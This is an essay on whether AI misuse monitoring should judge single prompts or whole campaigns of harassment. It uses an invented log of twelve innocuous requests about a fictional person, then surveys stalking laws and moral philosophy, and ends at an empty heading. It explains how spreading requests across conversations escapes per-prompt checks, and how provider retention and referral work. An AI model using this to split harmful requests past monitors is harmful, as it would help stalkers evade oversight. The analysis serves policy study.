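# Harassment built from harmless requests: should AI misuse monitoring judge the campaign or the single prompt?

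## The question, and one log of requests with two explanations

Misuse monitoring is how AI companies check whether people are using their systems to cause harm. The company that runs a system (the provider) can judge each request by itself or judge many requests together as a series. The choice hardly matters for a request to help build a bomb, because that one request reveals the purpose. Harassment is harder to judge because a person can ask for many small things about one individual, none of them objectionable, and end up with a dossier (a file of previously scattered facts) or the material for a campaign against that individual.

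The case for judging the series comes from writing on stalking, where each act may be entirely legal. Royakkers (2000) notes in *The Dutch Approach to Stalking Laws* that sending someone flowers once is clearly not stalking, but sending them every week against the recipient's wishes may be. VictimConnect, a US victim service, likewise warns that acts which seem harmless alone could be criminal in the context of stalking. *What is stalking?*, from the US stalking prevention centre SPARC, gives excessive texting as an example.

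Unlike flowers delivered to someone's door, a request to an AI system does not reach the person it concerns (the target), who is usually not a user and never learns of it. So it is an open question whether an idea about acts done to a person also applies to questions about a person.

### Twelve requests in six weeks

Suppose one user makes the following requests, all about a person named Robin Keller. Both Keller and the log are invented.

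| Day | Request |
|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise what Robin Keller has posted publicly this year. |
| 3 | Find the name of Keller's current employer. |
| 8 | Turn these notes into a dated timeline of every contact between Keller and me. |
| 11 | List the friends Keller and I have in common. |
| 15 | Tell me how this exchange of messages would strike an outsider. |
| 18 | Check whether Keller goes by any other names. |
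| 22 | Write a short formal letter to Keller about contact between us. |
| 25 | Find out which county Keller lives in now. |
| 30 | Pick the clearest photograph of Keller from these six. |
| 33 | Describe Keller's car from this picture. |
| 38 | Work out from my notes when Keller is usually at work. |
| 42 | Write half a page on how all this has affected me. |

A cautious system might refuse the requests about the county or the working hours. But no line contains a threat or an insult, and people ask for each of these things every day for ordinary reasons. There is little research to use in place of an invented log. McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible No More*, went through more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 on chatbots and violence against women and girls, a subject in which they include chatbots' help with stalking and harassment.

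In the first explanation, the user is a man whose relationship with Keller ended in the spring. She has told him to stop contacting her. He reads the summary of her posts to keep up with her life, he asks their mutual friends for news, and the letter is another unwanted message. By the sixth week he knows where she works, when she is there and which car is hers. He may not see himself as a harasser. Royakkers quotes a Michigan man who kept writing to a schoolteacher after she had turned him down: "I've been trying to court you, not stalk you."

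In the second explanation, the user is a woman in California, and Keller is a former colleague who harasses her. She is preparing to ask a court for a civil harassment restraining order, which can forbid him to contact her or come near her. The paperwork for that order explains most of the log. In Fresno County Superior Court's packet of forms, *Starting Your Civil Harassment Restraining Order* (2026), the applicant gives the date of the latest incident, names anyone else who was there, and describes earlier incidents with their dates. She also has to say why she is filing in that county, and one accepted reason is that the other person lives there. The packet recommends bringing threatening letters, emails and telephone messages, as well as sworn statements from witnesses. That explains the timeline, the county, the outsider's reading of the messages and the list of mutual friends, any of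 whom may have seen something. She also needs the half page on how she has been affected, because harassment by repeated acts has to have caused "substantial emotional distress".

A companion form, the Judicial Council of California's *Confidential Information for Law Enforcement* (2024), gives police details they need to enforce the order. It has fields for other names the person uses, his vehicle and its plate number, and his employer's name and address. Of the details about him, only his name is required; the rest are labeled helpful.

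Then somebody has to hand Keller the papers. California Courts' *Serving court papers* recommends giving a hired process server a photograph of the person being served, if possible, and a list of times and places where that person will be easy to find. A sheriff will serve the papers for free, but the applicant must have an address or location for Keller, according to California Courts' *Sheriff serves your Request for a Restraining Order*. The photograph and the working hours are probably the two most sinister items in the log under the first explanation, but under the second they are what a court's self-help page recommends.

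The same is true outside California. For applicants in Oklahoma, WomensLaw's *Bring photo ID for you and identifying information about the abuser* (2023) lists a photograph, home and work addresses, phone numbers, and a description of the abuser's car with its plate number. The National Center for Victims of Crime's *Stalking Incident and Behavior Log* is a blank form with columns for the date, time, place and witnesses of each incident, and an instruction to attach a photograph of the stalker. Even the formal letter has a use, since Royakkers counts conduct as unwanted only once the victim has made that clear to the other person, and a letter is one way to do it.

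The Fresno packet also shows how little anyone can learn from the act alone. The applicant fills in the other person's address if she knows it. The same form states that the court will order the other person not to take any action to get the address or location of anyone the order protects, unless a judge finds good cause to leave that term out. So the applicant might look up his address to complete the form, but once the order is made, he would breach it by trying to find hers.

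Real users would often say more than this one does. A real applicant would probably mention the court, and a real harasser might let his anger show. The log contains no such remarks because it is designed to be a hard case. Even a stated purpose would be weak evidence, because anyone can type one. Similarly, Royakkers pointed out that someone who complains of being stalked may be lying, or may even be the stalker.

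### What the provider has in front of it

A prompt is whatever a user types or uploads in one turn. A conversation, or chat, is a series of prompts and answers in a single thread. The model, the trained program that writes the answers, by default uses only the text of that thread. An account is the login under which the provider stores a user's conversations. Chat memory carries notes from earlier conversations into later ones so users don't have to repeat themselves. According to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, ChatGPT users can choose a temporary chat, which creates no memories, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

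An AI agent takes a goal and works through the steps itself, including searching, opening pages and writing files. If a user asked an agent to prepare a file on Robin Keller, it could complete most of the log's six weeks of requests in one session. The user would type one prompt, and the agent's own steps would make up the series.

The provider can look across conversations for as long as it keeps them, even where the model cannot. An ordinary ChatGPT conversation stays in the account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then deletes it permanently within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also clears deleted consumer chats within 30 days. If its automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to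 seven, according to *How long do you store my data?*. Providers also hold account information. OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* lists name, email address, payment information and transaction history among the data that authorities can demand.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that some misuse can be detected only across many requests, as the log illustrates. For its most capable models, the company therefore keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default, even for business customers who could previously have had nothing stored, though it offers some of them a temporary exception. If the provider in our example kept data for only 30 days, the first four requests, including those about the employer, the timeline and the mutual friends, would be gone by the time the user made the last one on day 42.

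The provider's records lack some important facts, such as whether Keller has told the user to stop, what the user did with the letter, and what the user asked a rival company's system.

### Five levels of judgement

At what level should a provider judge misuse? Suppose the user spread the twelve requests over nine conversations on one account, with at most two in each.

| Level | What the provider judges together | How the log looks there |
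|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One request | An ordinary errand, twelve times over |
| Conversation | Everything in one chat | One or two errands about Keller |
| Account | All conversations under one login | Twelve requests about one person in six weeks |
| Several accounts | Logins that seem to belong to one person, or to people acting together | The same twelve, plus whatever the user or any helpers asked elsewhere |
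| Target | Everything that anyone asks about one person | All of that, plus requests by Keller's friends, employer and anyone else who is curious |

Only at the account level do the twelve requests show six weeks of attention to one person. A check that scores each prompt or conversation separately will miss this pattern. But the account log does not distinguish the two users, because the former partner and the applicant produce the same twelve lines. A provider that reads the log learns that the requests form a series, but not whether the series is harassment. Anyone who proposes to judge the campaign has to explain both how to find the series and how to tell a harassing one from an innocent one, and more memory helps mainly with finding it.

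Judging by target would require a provider to sort requests by the people they are about, most of whom have no dealings with the provider. The first four levels all start from a user, who has at least accepted the provider's terms.

Providers have already begun to look beyond the single prompt. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI accepts that a message may seem harmless on its own while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse. When its automated systems flag an account or a conversation, trained staff review it in context, including relevant patterns of behaviour over time. OpenAI has also given ChatGPT itself a limited view across conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited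 time and uses only when a serious concern comes up.

Those notes are for cases of suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI mentions biology and cyber security as possible extensions, but not harassment. Nothing in the Keller log would obviously cause the system to write such a note, because no single conversation contains a warning sign. Other providers may do less. McGlynn and colleagues found that some chatbot companies whose policies forbid harassment do not actively search for violations.

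### Refusal, suspension and referral

The provider's response determines how much the choice of level matters. The mildest response is a refusal, in which the model declines all or part of one request and the user can carry on with everything else. Refusing the question about Keller's working hours would delay the applicant a little, and the former partner by about the same amount.

A suspension takes away a user's account temporarily or permanently, and providers usually call a permanent suspension a ban. OpenAI's ban can extend to the user's other accounts and to attempts to open new ones, and the user can appeal. If the applicant were suspended in the fifth week, she could lose her timeline shortly before a hearing.

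In a referral, the provider gives the police information about a user on its own initiative rather than in response to a demand. When governments request user data, OpenAI (2026) discloses it only on valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Its stated test for referrals is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, the company made more than 200 referrals that quarter but gave no baseline for comparison. Anthropic has also referred a user. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas.

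A provider can suspend a user without referring the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account of the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting in Canada about eight months before the attack but did not contact the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

One referral began with messages similar to those in the Keller log. In March 2026 a 25-year-old Florida man started telling ChatGPT about a recent break-up, including his former girlfriend's interests and the places she often went. His messages soon turned into threats to rape and kill her, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by USA Today. He pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking and two other felonies. His threats made the earlier messages easy to interpret.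 The Keller log contains no such threats, so a provider that wanted to act on it would have only the pattern of requests as evidence.

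## Course of conduct: how stalking law judges a series

Lawmakers have spent more than thirty years working out when a pattern of acts should count as a crime. California passed the first American anti-stalking law in 1990. The year before, a man had shot the actress Rebecca Schaeffer dead at her front door. According to Royakkers, he had sent her disjointed letters with no threat of violence and hired a detective to find her address. In 1990, four women in Orange County were killed by men they had already reported for stalking. By 1993 every US state had a law that covered stalking.

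These laws are based on a course of conduct, meaning a series of acts with a common purpose or target that a court judges together. The Victims' Commissioner for England and Wales has blamed poor responses to stalking partly on police officers "viewing incidents in isolation". The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Stalking or Harassment*, directs prosecutors there to consider everything the victim experienced, regardless of which separate offences the police investigated.

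But a series of acts is only one element of the offence. Lawmakers combine it with some of the following: a single target, unwanted contact, an effect on the target, a reasonable person's view of the conduct, the stalker's state of mind, and the lack of a legitimate purpose. Some laws also require a threat.

### Five laws

California Penal Code section 646.9 covers anyone who wilfully and maliciously harasses another person, or repeatedly follows them, and who also makes a credible threat. The threat must be intended to put the victim in reasonable fear for their own safety or their family's. Counsel Stack's *California § 646.9* (2026) gives the wording in force since January 2026.

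In English law, section 1 of the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 prohibits a person from pursuing a course of conduct that amounts to harassment of another if he "knows or ought to know" that it does. Since November 2012, section 2A has made such conduct the separate offence of stalking if the acts are of a kind associated with stalking.

The US federal stalking statute, 18 U.S.C. 2261A, applies to people who cross state lines or use the mail, the internet or similar services. According to the text in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2261A*, they must intend to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to put someone under surveillance for one of those purposes. Congress last amended the statute in 2020, according to PolicyRisk's *§2261A Stalking*.

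Article 285b of the Dutch criminal code defines stalking as unlawfully, systematically and intentionally invading another person's private life, as the law firm Law & More explains in *Stalking under Dutch law*. The offender must aim to frighten the victim or force them to do, not do or tolerate something. Prosecutors can act only if the victim files a complaint within three months.

Singapore recently set out rules specifically for online stalking. In *Online stalking*, its Ministry of Law describes the offence as a course of online conduct likely to cause the victim harassment, alarm, distress or humiliation.

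| Law | Number of acts | Effect on the victim | State of mind | Threat needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 646.9 | Two or more for harassment | Substantial emotional distress, both actual and reasonable | Malice, and intent to cause fear | Yes, though a pattern can imply it |
| England and Wales, section 2A | Two or more occasions | Harassment, which includes alarm or distress | Knew or ought to have known | No |
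| US federal, 2261A (online) | Two or more | Reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or substantial distress that was caused, attempted or to be expected | Intent to harass, intimidate or worse | No |
| Netherlands, 285b | No number, but "systematically" | Invasion of private life | Intent, with an aim to force or frighten | No |
| Singapore, ministry guidance | Usually more than one occasion | Likely harassment, alarm, distress or humiliation | None mentioned | No |

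### Two acts and a link between them

Two acts can be enough in three of the five. California counts two or more acts over a period of time, "however short", if they show a continuity of purpose, according to UCSB Police's *California Penal Code §646.9*. Justia's *CALCRIM No. 1301. Stalking*, the instruction that California judges read to juries, defines "repeatedly" as more than once. The federal definition, in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2266*, is nearly identical to California's but does not mention a period of time.

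English judges are wary of convicting on the minimum number of incidents. In *DPP v Lau* (2000) the court held that the fewer the incidents and the further apart they are, the less reasonable it is to find a course of conduct. *Pratt v DPP* (2001) added that the incidents must be connected in type and context. They need not resemble each other. A shared motive may link them, but the Crown Prosecution Service reminds prosecutors that they do not have to prove one. Even kind gestures can belong to the series, since some stalkers use them to make the abuse look as if it had stopped. Old incidents can count too, because the six-month limit for starting a prosecution for the less serious English offences runs from the last incident.

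Singapore's guidance comes closest to dropping the requirement of repetition. A single episode can be stalking if it is prolonged, or if the same person has already been convicted of stalking the same victim. In the second case, the earlier offence in effect counts as the rest of the series. The Dutch wording leaves the courts to decide what is systematic.

A single target usually helps link the acts, but the stalker does not have to approach that person. Singapore's examples include contacting a person's friends, relatives or colleagues about that person, and a stalker can victimise a parent by repeatedly targeting their child. The Crown Prosecution Service also recognises harassment by proxy, in which the stalker harasses the victim through relatives or a new partner.

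### Unwanted contact and its effects

The English, Californian and federal provisions do not use the word "unwanted", but they cover the idea through the effect on the victim, because people are rarely distressed by attention they welcome. The Crown Prosecution Service does describe stalking as fixated, obsessive, unwanted and repeated behaviour. A clear refusal is good evidence that attention is unwanted, and one of Singapore's examples is someone who keeps posting on a person's social media pages after that person has asked them to stop.

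California has the most demanding test for the effect on the victim. The conduct must be the kind that would cause a reasonable person substantial emotional distress, and it must also have distressed the actual victim. Under the federal statute, a prosecutor can succeed even if the victim was not distressed, as long as the stalker tried to cause such distress or the conduct would reasonably be expected to cause it.

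England's more serious stalking offence, which carries up to ten years in prison, depends heavily on how the victim reacted. The prosecutor has to show that the victim feared violence, or suffered serious alarm or distress with a substantial adverse effect on daily life. Examples include changing the route to work, adding locks or alarms, and moving house. This requirement is hard to meet when victims hide their fear, and harder still when they do not know that anyone is stalking them.

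The British government plans to change this. On 26 November 2026 it announced a single stalking offence to replace the current two, in the Home Office's *Biggest shake-up of stalking laws in over a decade* (2026). The new offence would focus on the stalker's behaviour instead of the victim's response, and ministers are considering a reasonable-person test of that behaviour's likely impact. The parents of Alice Ruggles, whose former boyfriend stalked and killed her ten years ago, are among its supporters and said the change would protect "stoic victims like Alice". The plan is not yet law, but the government has promised to legislate when parliamentary time allows.

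Courts use the reasonable person test for two purposes. In California it is a test of harm, so that someone who is only an ordinary nuisance does not become a criminal because the victim is unusually sensitive. Section 1 of the English Act uses it to decide blame. A defendant ought to have known that he was harassing someone if a reasonable person "in possession of the same information" would have thought so. It is therefore harder for him to plead ignorance after five refusals than after none.

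### What the stalker meant

The laws differ most on state of mind, and the case of the Michigan man who insisted that he was courting a schoolteacher shows how much depends on it. He was a 32-year-old sign maker named Archambeau. He and the teacher, whom Royakkers calls Jane, talked on America Online and arranged to meet. She became uneasy when he started to speak of marriage and children, and she told him that she had no romantic interest in him. He kept sending e-mails, telephone messages and letters. She repeatedly asked him to stop e-mailing and finally went to court under Michigan's anti-stalking law, but the case never reached a final decision.

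Royakkers thinks Archambeau was plainly a stalker and that California's law would not have covered him, since he neither threatened Jane nor meant to frighten her. Section 1 of the English Act probably would have, because a reasonable person who had read her refusals would have recognised the later messages as harassment, whatever he felt. A federal prosecutor would have had to persuade a jury that his persistence showed an intent to harass. The Dutch wording might also cover him, because he was arguably trying to force her to tolerate his attention. Royakkers says a court applying the Dutch bill would determine intent objectively, by what a reasonable person should have known, which brings the bill closer to the English test than its wording suggests.

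If prosecutors must prove that a stalker wanted to frighten his victim, one who is deluded or infatuated can escape conviction however much harm he does. An "ought to know" test covers him, but it also puts people who are merely obtuse at risk of a criminal record.

### Good reasons for persistence

Some people pursue others persistently for good reasons, and lawmakers have had to allow for them. California's definition of harassment covers only conduct that "serves no legitimate purpose", and the state also excludes constitutionally protected activity. In England the burden is on the defendant, who must show under section 1 of the Act that he was preventing or detecting crime, that he was acting under a legal rule or requirement, or that his conduct was reasonable in the circumstances. The woman who compiles a file on Keller for her restraining order could rely on at least the last of these.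 The federal statute has no such exception, but it requires an intent to harass, which she would not have.

### Royakkers's definition and its two claims

Royakkers wanted one definition because the existing ones produced very different counts. A study of students at one university, using a broad definition, found that 30% of the women and 17% of the men had been stalked. A national survey that required a high level of fear found that about 8% of women and 2% of men had been. The definition may not explain the whole gap, since students are not typical of the country, but it clearly affects who counts as a victim.

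He calls stalking a form of mental assault and gives it six parts:

1. The acts are repeated, with some regularity over a certain period.
2. They are unwanted, and the victim has made this clear in words, in writing or by body language.
3. They are disruptive, both to this victim and to a reasonable person in the same situation.
4. They break into the victim's "life-world", the physical, mental and emotional space that a person needs in order to live and develop.
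5. The stalker and the victim have no romantic relationship, or no longer have one.
6. The stalker's motives come, directly or indirectly, from love or sexual desire.

The last two parts of Royakkers's definition are meant to separate stalking from workplace bullying, domestic violence and quarrels between neighbours. Legislators have mostly not followed him on motive. Oxford University Press's *Protection from harassment or stalking* (2016) points out that the English Act came from high-profile stalking cases but covers a range of other activities. Royakkers himself later welcomes the Dutch bill's protection of victims of other kinds of mental assault.

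He also proposes a minimum of two harassing acts a week for six months, which he adapted from research on bullying at work. This would make studies easier to compare, but it would work badly as a legal rule. The weekly flowers in his own first example would not qualify, because they arrive at half the required rate. He also praises the Dutch approach for letting the authorities step in as early as possible, which is hard to reconcile with a six-month wait. None of the five laws has a similar threshold.

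Royakkers adds what he calls a cumulative effect to the six parts, and in doing so makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the separate acts need not be crimes, which is simply the law. The examples in section 2A of the English Act include contacting a person, publishing material about them, watching them, loitering in a public place and monitoring their use of the internet. Many people do one or more of these every week without breaking any law, so the section describes them as associated with stalking "in particular circumstances". The Crown Prosecution Service's examples of how stalkers use the internet even include locating personal information about a victim.

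He also claims that the separate acts "cannot by themselves cause the mental abuse", which is doubtful. His own list of harassing acts includes threatening letters, assault, deliberate car collisions, burglary and theft. One death threat can leave a person afraid for years. If a court took the definition literally, it would have to exclude campaigns that contain an act that grave, and those most need a response. The psychologist Darrah Westrup, whom he cites in support, makes the more modest point that victims may not experience the separate acts as intrusive.

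A weaker version, that no single act has to be enough to cause the harm, is easier to defend. It still covers the flowers and the Archambeau messages, and it does not exclude a stalker who also breaks a window.

### The vagueness dispute

When every act in a series may be lawful, it can be hard to know when the series becomes a crime. American courts treat this as a constitutional question. Due process requires a criminal statute to be clear enough that people of ordinary intelligence do not have to guess at its meaning, and to guard against arbitrary enforcement. A related doctrine, overbreadth, protects lawful speech and conduct from statutes that cover too much.

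The word "harassment" is easy to attack on these grounds. Royakkers describes an Oregon appeal over a law against alarming or annoying others without a legitimate purpose. The judges found no sufficient way to separate antisocial behaviour from behaviour that people tolerate, and gave the example of someone who is always late for appointments.

The usual reply to the objection that stalking laws are too vague is that they can require a threat. The legal writer M. K. Boychuk argued that this requirement excludes innocent and protected activity, and so might save a statute that would otherwise be too vague. Requiring intent helps in a similar way, because a person who sets out to frighten someone has little basis for claiming that the law gave him no warning.

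Royakkers answers that requiring a threat leaves out most victims. In the national survey, fewer than half of the people identified as stalking victims had received a direct threat, although they were very frightened or feared injury or death. The requirement also keeps the police from acting until late in the campaign. He adds that California's law could not have helped Schaeffer, who knew of no threat. But his own definition might not have helped her either, because nothing in his account shows that she had told the man to stop.

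The survey figure is strong evidence against a law that requires an explicit threat, but weaker evidence against California's. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 221* (2025), a credible threat there can be "implied by a pattern of conduct", and the prosecutor need not prove that the stalker meant to carry it out. Some victims in the survey who received no direct threat may well have faced an implied one. But counting implied threats brings back some of the original vagueness, because people have to work out when a run of otherwise lawful acts becomes a threat. The requirement that the stalker intend to cause fear probably does more than the threat requirement to separate stalking from lawful conduct.

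The case law does not settle the matter. Californian courts had upheld the statute in five cases when Royakkers wrote, but all five involved explicit threats or extreme behaviour, including a man who had firebombed his former wife's house, so they give little indication of how a court would treat a quieter campaign. The argument came up again in 2025, when California expanded the definition of a credible threat to include threats against a victim's pets. ACLU California Action, a civil liberties group, objected that the wider wording could criminalise conduct that was insensitive or unwelcome but not true stalking. So far, few people seem to go to state prison under the law. The Senate analysis counted 77 new admissions in 2024 with stalking as the main offence and another 55 for stalking in breach of a court order, excluding county jail sentences.

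Dutch legislators tried to avoid the problem by leaving out the word "harassment". They based the offence on private life, a phrase that Dutch civil courts and the European Court of Human Rights had already interpreted in many cases. Royakkers thinks this makes the offence clear enough, but concedes that private life is hard to define and that the bill covered more than its drafters intended. Malsch (2007), in *Stalking*, examined 77 cases tried by Dutch courts and found that prosecutors had brought many cases under the law despite criticism of it. So the wording is workable, though it may still leave people unsure of the law's limits.

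England has instead created the stalking protection order, which can order a person to stay away or otherwise restrict what they do, even if no court has convicted them. It requires less proof than a conviction, and the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 stalking factsheet* confirms that the judge decides on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard. The same Act lets criminal courts make such an order directly, whether they convict or acquit the defendant, as a minister explained in UK Parliament's *Stalking* (2026). That power took effect on 26 November.

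### Counterman and the punishment of speech

Much stalking consists of messages, so stalking law in the United States has to account for the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Supreme Court addressed this issue in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Over about two years, Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. She never answered and blocked him several times, but each time he opened a new account and kept writing. Some messages were mundane, such as an offer to bring her something from the shop. Others suggested that he was watching her or told her to die. She became afraid to walk alone and cancelled some performances.

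Colorado prosecuted Counterman for stalking over the messages. Its courts asked whether a reasonable person would have seen them as threats, and did not require proof that he was aware of this. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that this was not enough. To punish someone for a true threat (a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence), the state must show that the speaker had some understanding of how threatening the words were. Recklessness is enough, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. The state does not need to prove that the speaker wanted to frighten anyone.

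That is a compromise between the English and Californian positions. A pure "ought to know" test is too weak for an American prosecution that rests on threatening words, but the Constitution does not require intent to cause fear, as California's statute does. The ruling covers only punishment for what someone said. It does not decide what prosecutors must prove against a person who follows someone home or waits outside an office. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result, thought that prosecuting repeated, unwanted, direct contact raised fewer free-speech concerns than prosecuting the content of words.

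### Why persistence is never enough

Counterman was clearly persistent, but the Court still required proof of what he understood. The other laws also require more than persistence. California requires malice, actual distress and a threat, while federal prosecutors have to prove a hostile intent. Even the English offence, which requires the least proof of the defendant's state of mind, applies only to conduct that amounts to harassment and allows him to show that it was reasonable. A reporter who telephones a minister's office every morning for a month has one target, a continuity of purpose and an unwilling listener, but she would ordinarily commit no offence under any of these laws.

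Singapore's Ministry of Law advises that following someone's public social media account and regularly checking it for updates is unlikely to be online stalking, especially if the account holder has done nothing to stop or restrict the follower. Even if a person did this every day for years, a court would need to know something more to call it stalking, such as whether they had also trailed the account holder in the street.

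## Why a series can be wrong when no single act is

A stalker can protest that he is only taking the bus or going to the shops. The Cambridge philosopher Sophie Barnett asks how to answer him, which is difficult because he is free to make each trip. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued that if an action does not violate someone's moral right to privacy, extending it over time cannot violate that right either. On their view, the right to privacy does not protect anyone against stalking. *Why Extending Actions through Time Can Violate a Moral Right to Privacy* replies that their reasoning fails even on their own definition of the right.

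Even if Persson and Savulescu are right about privacy, stalking could be wrong for another reason. Philosophers have written little about what that reason might be, and Barnett counts only two attempts before her own. But they have written a lot about small acts that do harm together. Three explanations are worth testing: small harms add up, a refusal changes the meaning of later acts, or each act carries out a plan that is itself wrong.

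### Small harms that add up

The simplest explanation treats the harm of the series as a sum.

1. Each act makes the victim slightly worse off, perhaps by too little for her to notice.
2. Together, the acts make her much worse off.
3. It is wrong to make someone much worse off without a good reason, whether by one act or by many.
4. So the series is wrong, even if no act in it would be wrong alone.

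Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, defended this kind of reasoning with a case called the Bad Old Days. A thousand torturers have one victim each, and every victim starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No victim can feel the effect of a single turn, but by the end all are in severe pain. If imperceptible effects could never make an act wrong, no torturer would have done anything wrong all day, which is absurd. Each torturer, like a lone stalker, acts many times on one person, and Parfit can blame him for the total.

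Parfit argues that a victim's pain can change without her noticing. In his example, a thousand altruists each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will supply a thousand wounded, thirsty men in equal shares. After a hundred have poured, one more pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. If pain could not change unnoticeably, each man's thirst would still be at least as bad as it was before that pint, and the same would be true of every later pint. If "at least as bad as" carries over from step to step, it would follow that a man who drinks a whole pint suffers no less than one who drinks a tenth of a pint, which is false.

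That is plainly false, so one of the two assumptions must be wrong. Parfit thinks pain can change without the person noticing, because people make small mistakes about their own experiences. Anyone who disagrees must reject the step-by-step reasoning and accept that a set of acts can worsen someone's pain even though no single act does. On either view, people can't excuse an act by saying that the victim didn't notice it.

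Kagan (2011) examines cases in which a large group produces a bad result although no individual seems to make any difference. He argues that a long run of small contributions must cross a threshold somewhere, and that the contribution that crosses it triggers a harm. This fits stalking fairly well. Nine messages may only irritate a woman, and the tenth may make her change the locks. The sender does not know which message will have that effect, so he risks causing it with each one.

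Some acts in a series may have no effect at all. A woman who has received three hundred messages may delete the next one without a thought. Parfit shows that an effect can be real without being noticeable, but not that every act has an effect.

Parfit's hardest case is the Single Torturer, who works alone one morning. Natural causes have already put the victims in fairly severe pain, and he turns each switch once, knowing that nobody will feel it and that no other torturer will add to it. Parfit is inclined to think that the torturer acts wrongly, but admits that many people disagree. If they are right, an act with a tiny effect is wrong only when it belongs to a set of acts that together do serious harm. That would explain why a stalker's hundredth message is worse than a stranger's first, even if both have the same tiny effect.

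The harm of stalking also differs from pain that rises with each turn of a switch. Guelke and Sorell (2016), in *Violations of Privacy and Law*, describe it as "a kind of occupation of the mind". The victim becomes so preoccupied with what the stalker will do next that she can no longer think, choose and plan freely, and this can continue even when he is in prison. Brake (2023), in *How Can Philosophy Be Important in Times Like These?*, recalls the anxiety of expecting unwanted contact when she was being stalked. A victim in that state can suffer even on days when no message comes. It is then hard to say how much of the harm each message caused, but the series as a whole clearly did serious harm.

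### A bouquet after a refusal

The deleted message is easier to explain if its wrongness lies in what it means.

1. What a person tells someone by an act depends on what has already happened between them.
2. If a woman has refused a man and he sends another bouquet, he tells her that he does not accept her answer.
3. It is wrong to keep telling someone that her refusal does not count.
4. So the later bouquets are wrong, though the first was not.

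On this explanation, a single act in the series can be wrong after all. The tenth bouquet is wrong even though it looks exactly like the first, and only someone who knows about the refusal can tell them apart. Other events can also change what an act means. If a woman moves house to escape a man and he has a pizza delivered to her new address, he has told her that he knows where she lives.

Her refusal matters this much because nobody owes anyone else a close relationship. Guelke and Sorell argue that either partner may withdraw from intimacy at any time, even unreasonably, because otherwise the intimacy is forced. Brake argues that stalking is wrong because it is an attempt to force a personal relationship on someone. Oberlin College's *Elizabeth Brake will present the 2023 Rhoden Lecture* (2023) summarizes her as arguing that people's interest in being able to refuse such relationships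 is strong enough to give them a right to do so.

Guelke and Sorell also describe a hard case, a divorced man who sends his former wife one love letter a year for more than 30 years. They say he is not a stalker, though his behaviour probably belongs on a spectrum that includes stalking. If she had told him at the start that she wanted no more letters, every later letter would mean the same as the tenth bouquet, so a change of meaning cannot explain why he is less of a stalker than a man who sends flowers every week. The obvious difference is the amount of contact, and we have to go back to harms that add up to explain why that matters.

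Some victims cannot tell their stalker to stop because they do not know who it is. In sentencing remarks published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2025), a judge described a man who was in a relationship with his stalker, Damji, when the campaign began to affect his life. After several months he decided to leave London and work from Berlin for a while, hoping that this would end the campaign. The relationship broke down before he left, but he still did not know that Damji was responsible. The campaign included threats and abuse by email, which were wrong regardless of what came before, so a change in what the acts meant explains little of what was wrong with the campaign.

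### One plan behind every act

A third explanation is that the series is wrong because of its purpose. The judge called Damji's campaign "very deliberate and prolonged" and said its purpose was to destroy the man's good name and make him extremely anxious and afraid.

1. Each act is a step in carrying out one plan.
2. The plan is to wrong the victim, for example by frightening her.
3. Anyone who knowingly takes a step in such a plan acts wrongly, even if the same step would be innocent for someone else.
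4. So every act in the series is wrong, including the first.

A man does nothing wrong by buying a bus ticket to visit his mother, but buying the same ticket so he can wait outside a woman's office and scare her is wrong, even if the bus breaks down and he never gets there. A plan can therefore make an act wrong before the act has any effect, while added harm and a changed meaning cannot.

But some stalkers may not want to frighten anyone. Guelke and Sorell describe isolated or socially awkward people who keep making contact because they hope, against all the evidence, that it will win them love. Some stalkers think their persistence deserves a loving reply. A man like that, or like Archambeau with his letters to the schoolteacher, may sincerely believe he is courting. He has no plan to frighten her, so the second premise is false if it requires one.

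Brake's account suggests a way to repair the premise. The suitor may not plan to frighten the woman, but he does plan to carry on until she gives in. That plan is wrong even if he is fond of her, because he has decided in advance that her answer will not stop him. Brake says that when she was stalked, she felt her life "being wrapped into someone else's plans", and a suitor can do that to someone without malice. But the plan now counts as wrong because of how he treats her refusal, so it no longer explains the wrong independently of what has passed between them.

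Barnett rejects Brake's account, arguing that stalking does not create a personal relationship in the required sense. She thinks the stalker dominates his victim because his excessive attention diverts her mental resources, which gives him the capacity to control her choices. If that is what makes stalking wrong, a sincere suitor could commit the same wrong without planning to.

The repair also fails for a seriously deluded stalker. Royakkers describes stalkers with a mental disorder who imagine that the victim is already their partner or is in love with them. Such a man may not believe that anyone has refused him. As far as he knows, he is writing to someone who loves him, so he has no wrongful plan. His letters may still wrong the victim, since the harm to her is just as real, but it is much less clear that he is to blame.

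### When many people each add a little

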